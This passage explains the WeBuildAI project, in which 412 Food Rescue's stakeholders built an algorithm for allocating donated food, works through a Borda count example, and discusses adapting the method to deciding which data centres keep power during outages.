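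A project in Pittsburgh gave participants a more direct part in the formula. 412 Food Rescue, a charity, sends volunteers to collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations that feed people. Somebody has to choose the recipient of each donation, often trading need against the length of the drive. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues had donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff design an algorithm for this:

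1. Each participant compares pairs of possible recipients, which differ in things like poverty, distance and the time since their last donation. From these choices a program builds a model of the participant's priorities. Participants can also write their own scoring rules.
2. The participant looks at how the model behaves and decides whether it represents her views.
3. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients.
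4. The program combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives points for each place. With three candidates, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none.

Suppose five models rank three food banks. Three rank A first, B second and C last, and the other two rank B first, C second and A last. A simple vote for first place would choose A by three to two. The Borda count gives two points for each first place, one for each second and none for last, so A gets six points (3 × 2), B gets seven (3 × 1 + 2 × 2) and C gets two (2 × 1). B wins because no model ranks it last. The method tends to favour options that most people find acceptable, which is sensible when the decision will disappoint somebody.

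Lee and colleagues report that participants were confident in their models and that the resulting algorithm distributed food more fairly than the charity's staff had. Building it also exposed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. These gains came from a small group who already knew the charity, and sending a donation to the wrong place does far less damage than cutting power to the wrong place.

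The method would also need changes for electricity. If residents ranked actual feeders, most would try to save their own, and under a Borda count they could help it by ranking a strong rival last. A state regulator could avoid some of this by asking about kinds of users instead of feeders. Participants might compare a data centre that runs a hospital's records with one that trains AI models, or 1,000 homes on a freezing night with a cold store full of food. Their answers would help states decide what makes a data centre's work critical enough to keep its power when a neighbourhood loses its own, a question that Rosner's statement left to them.
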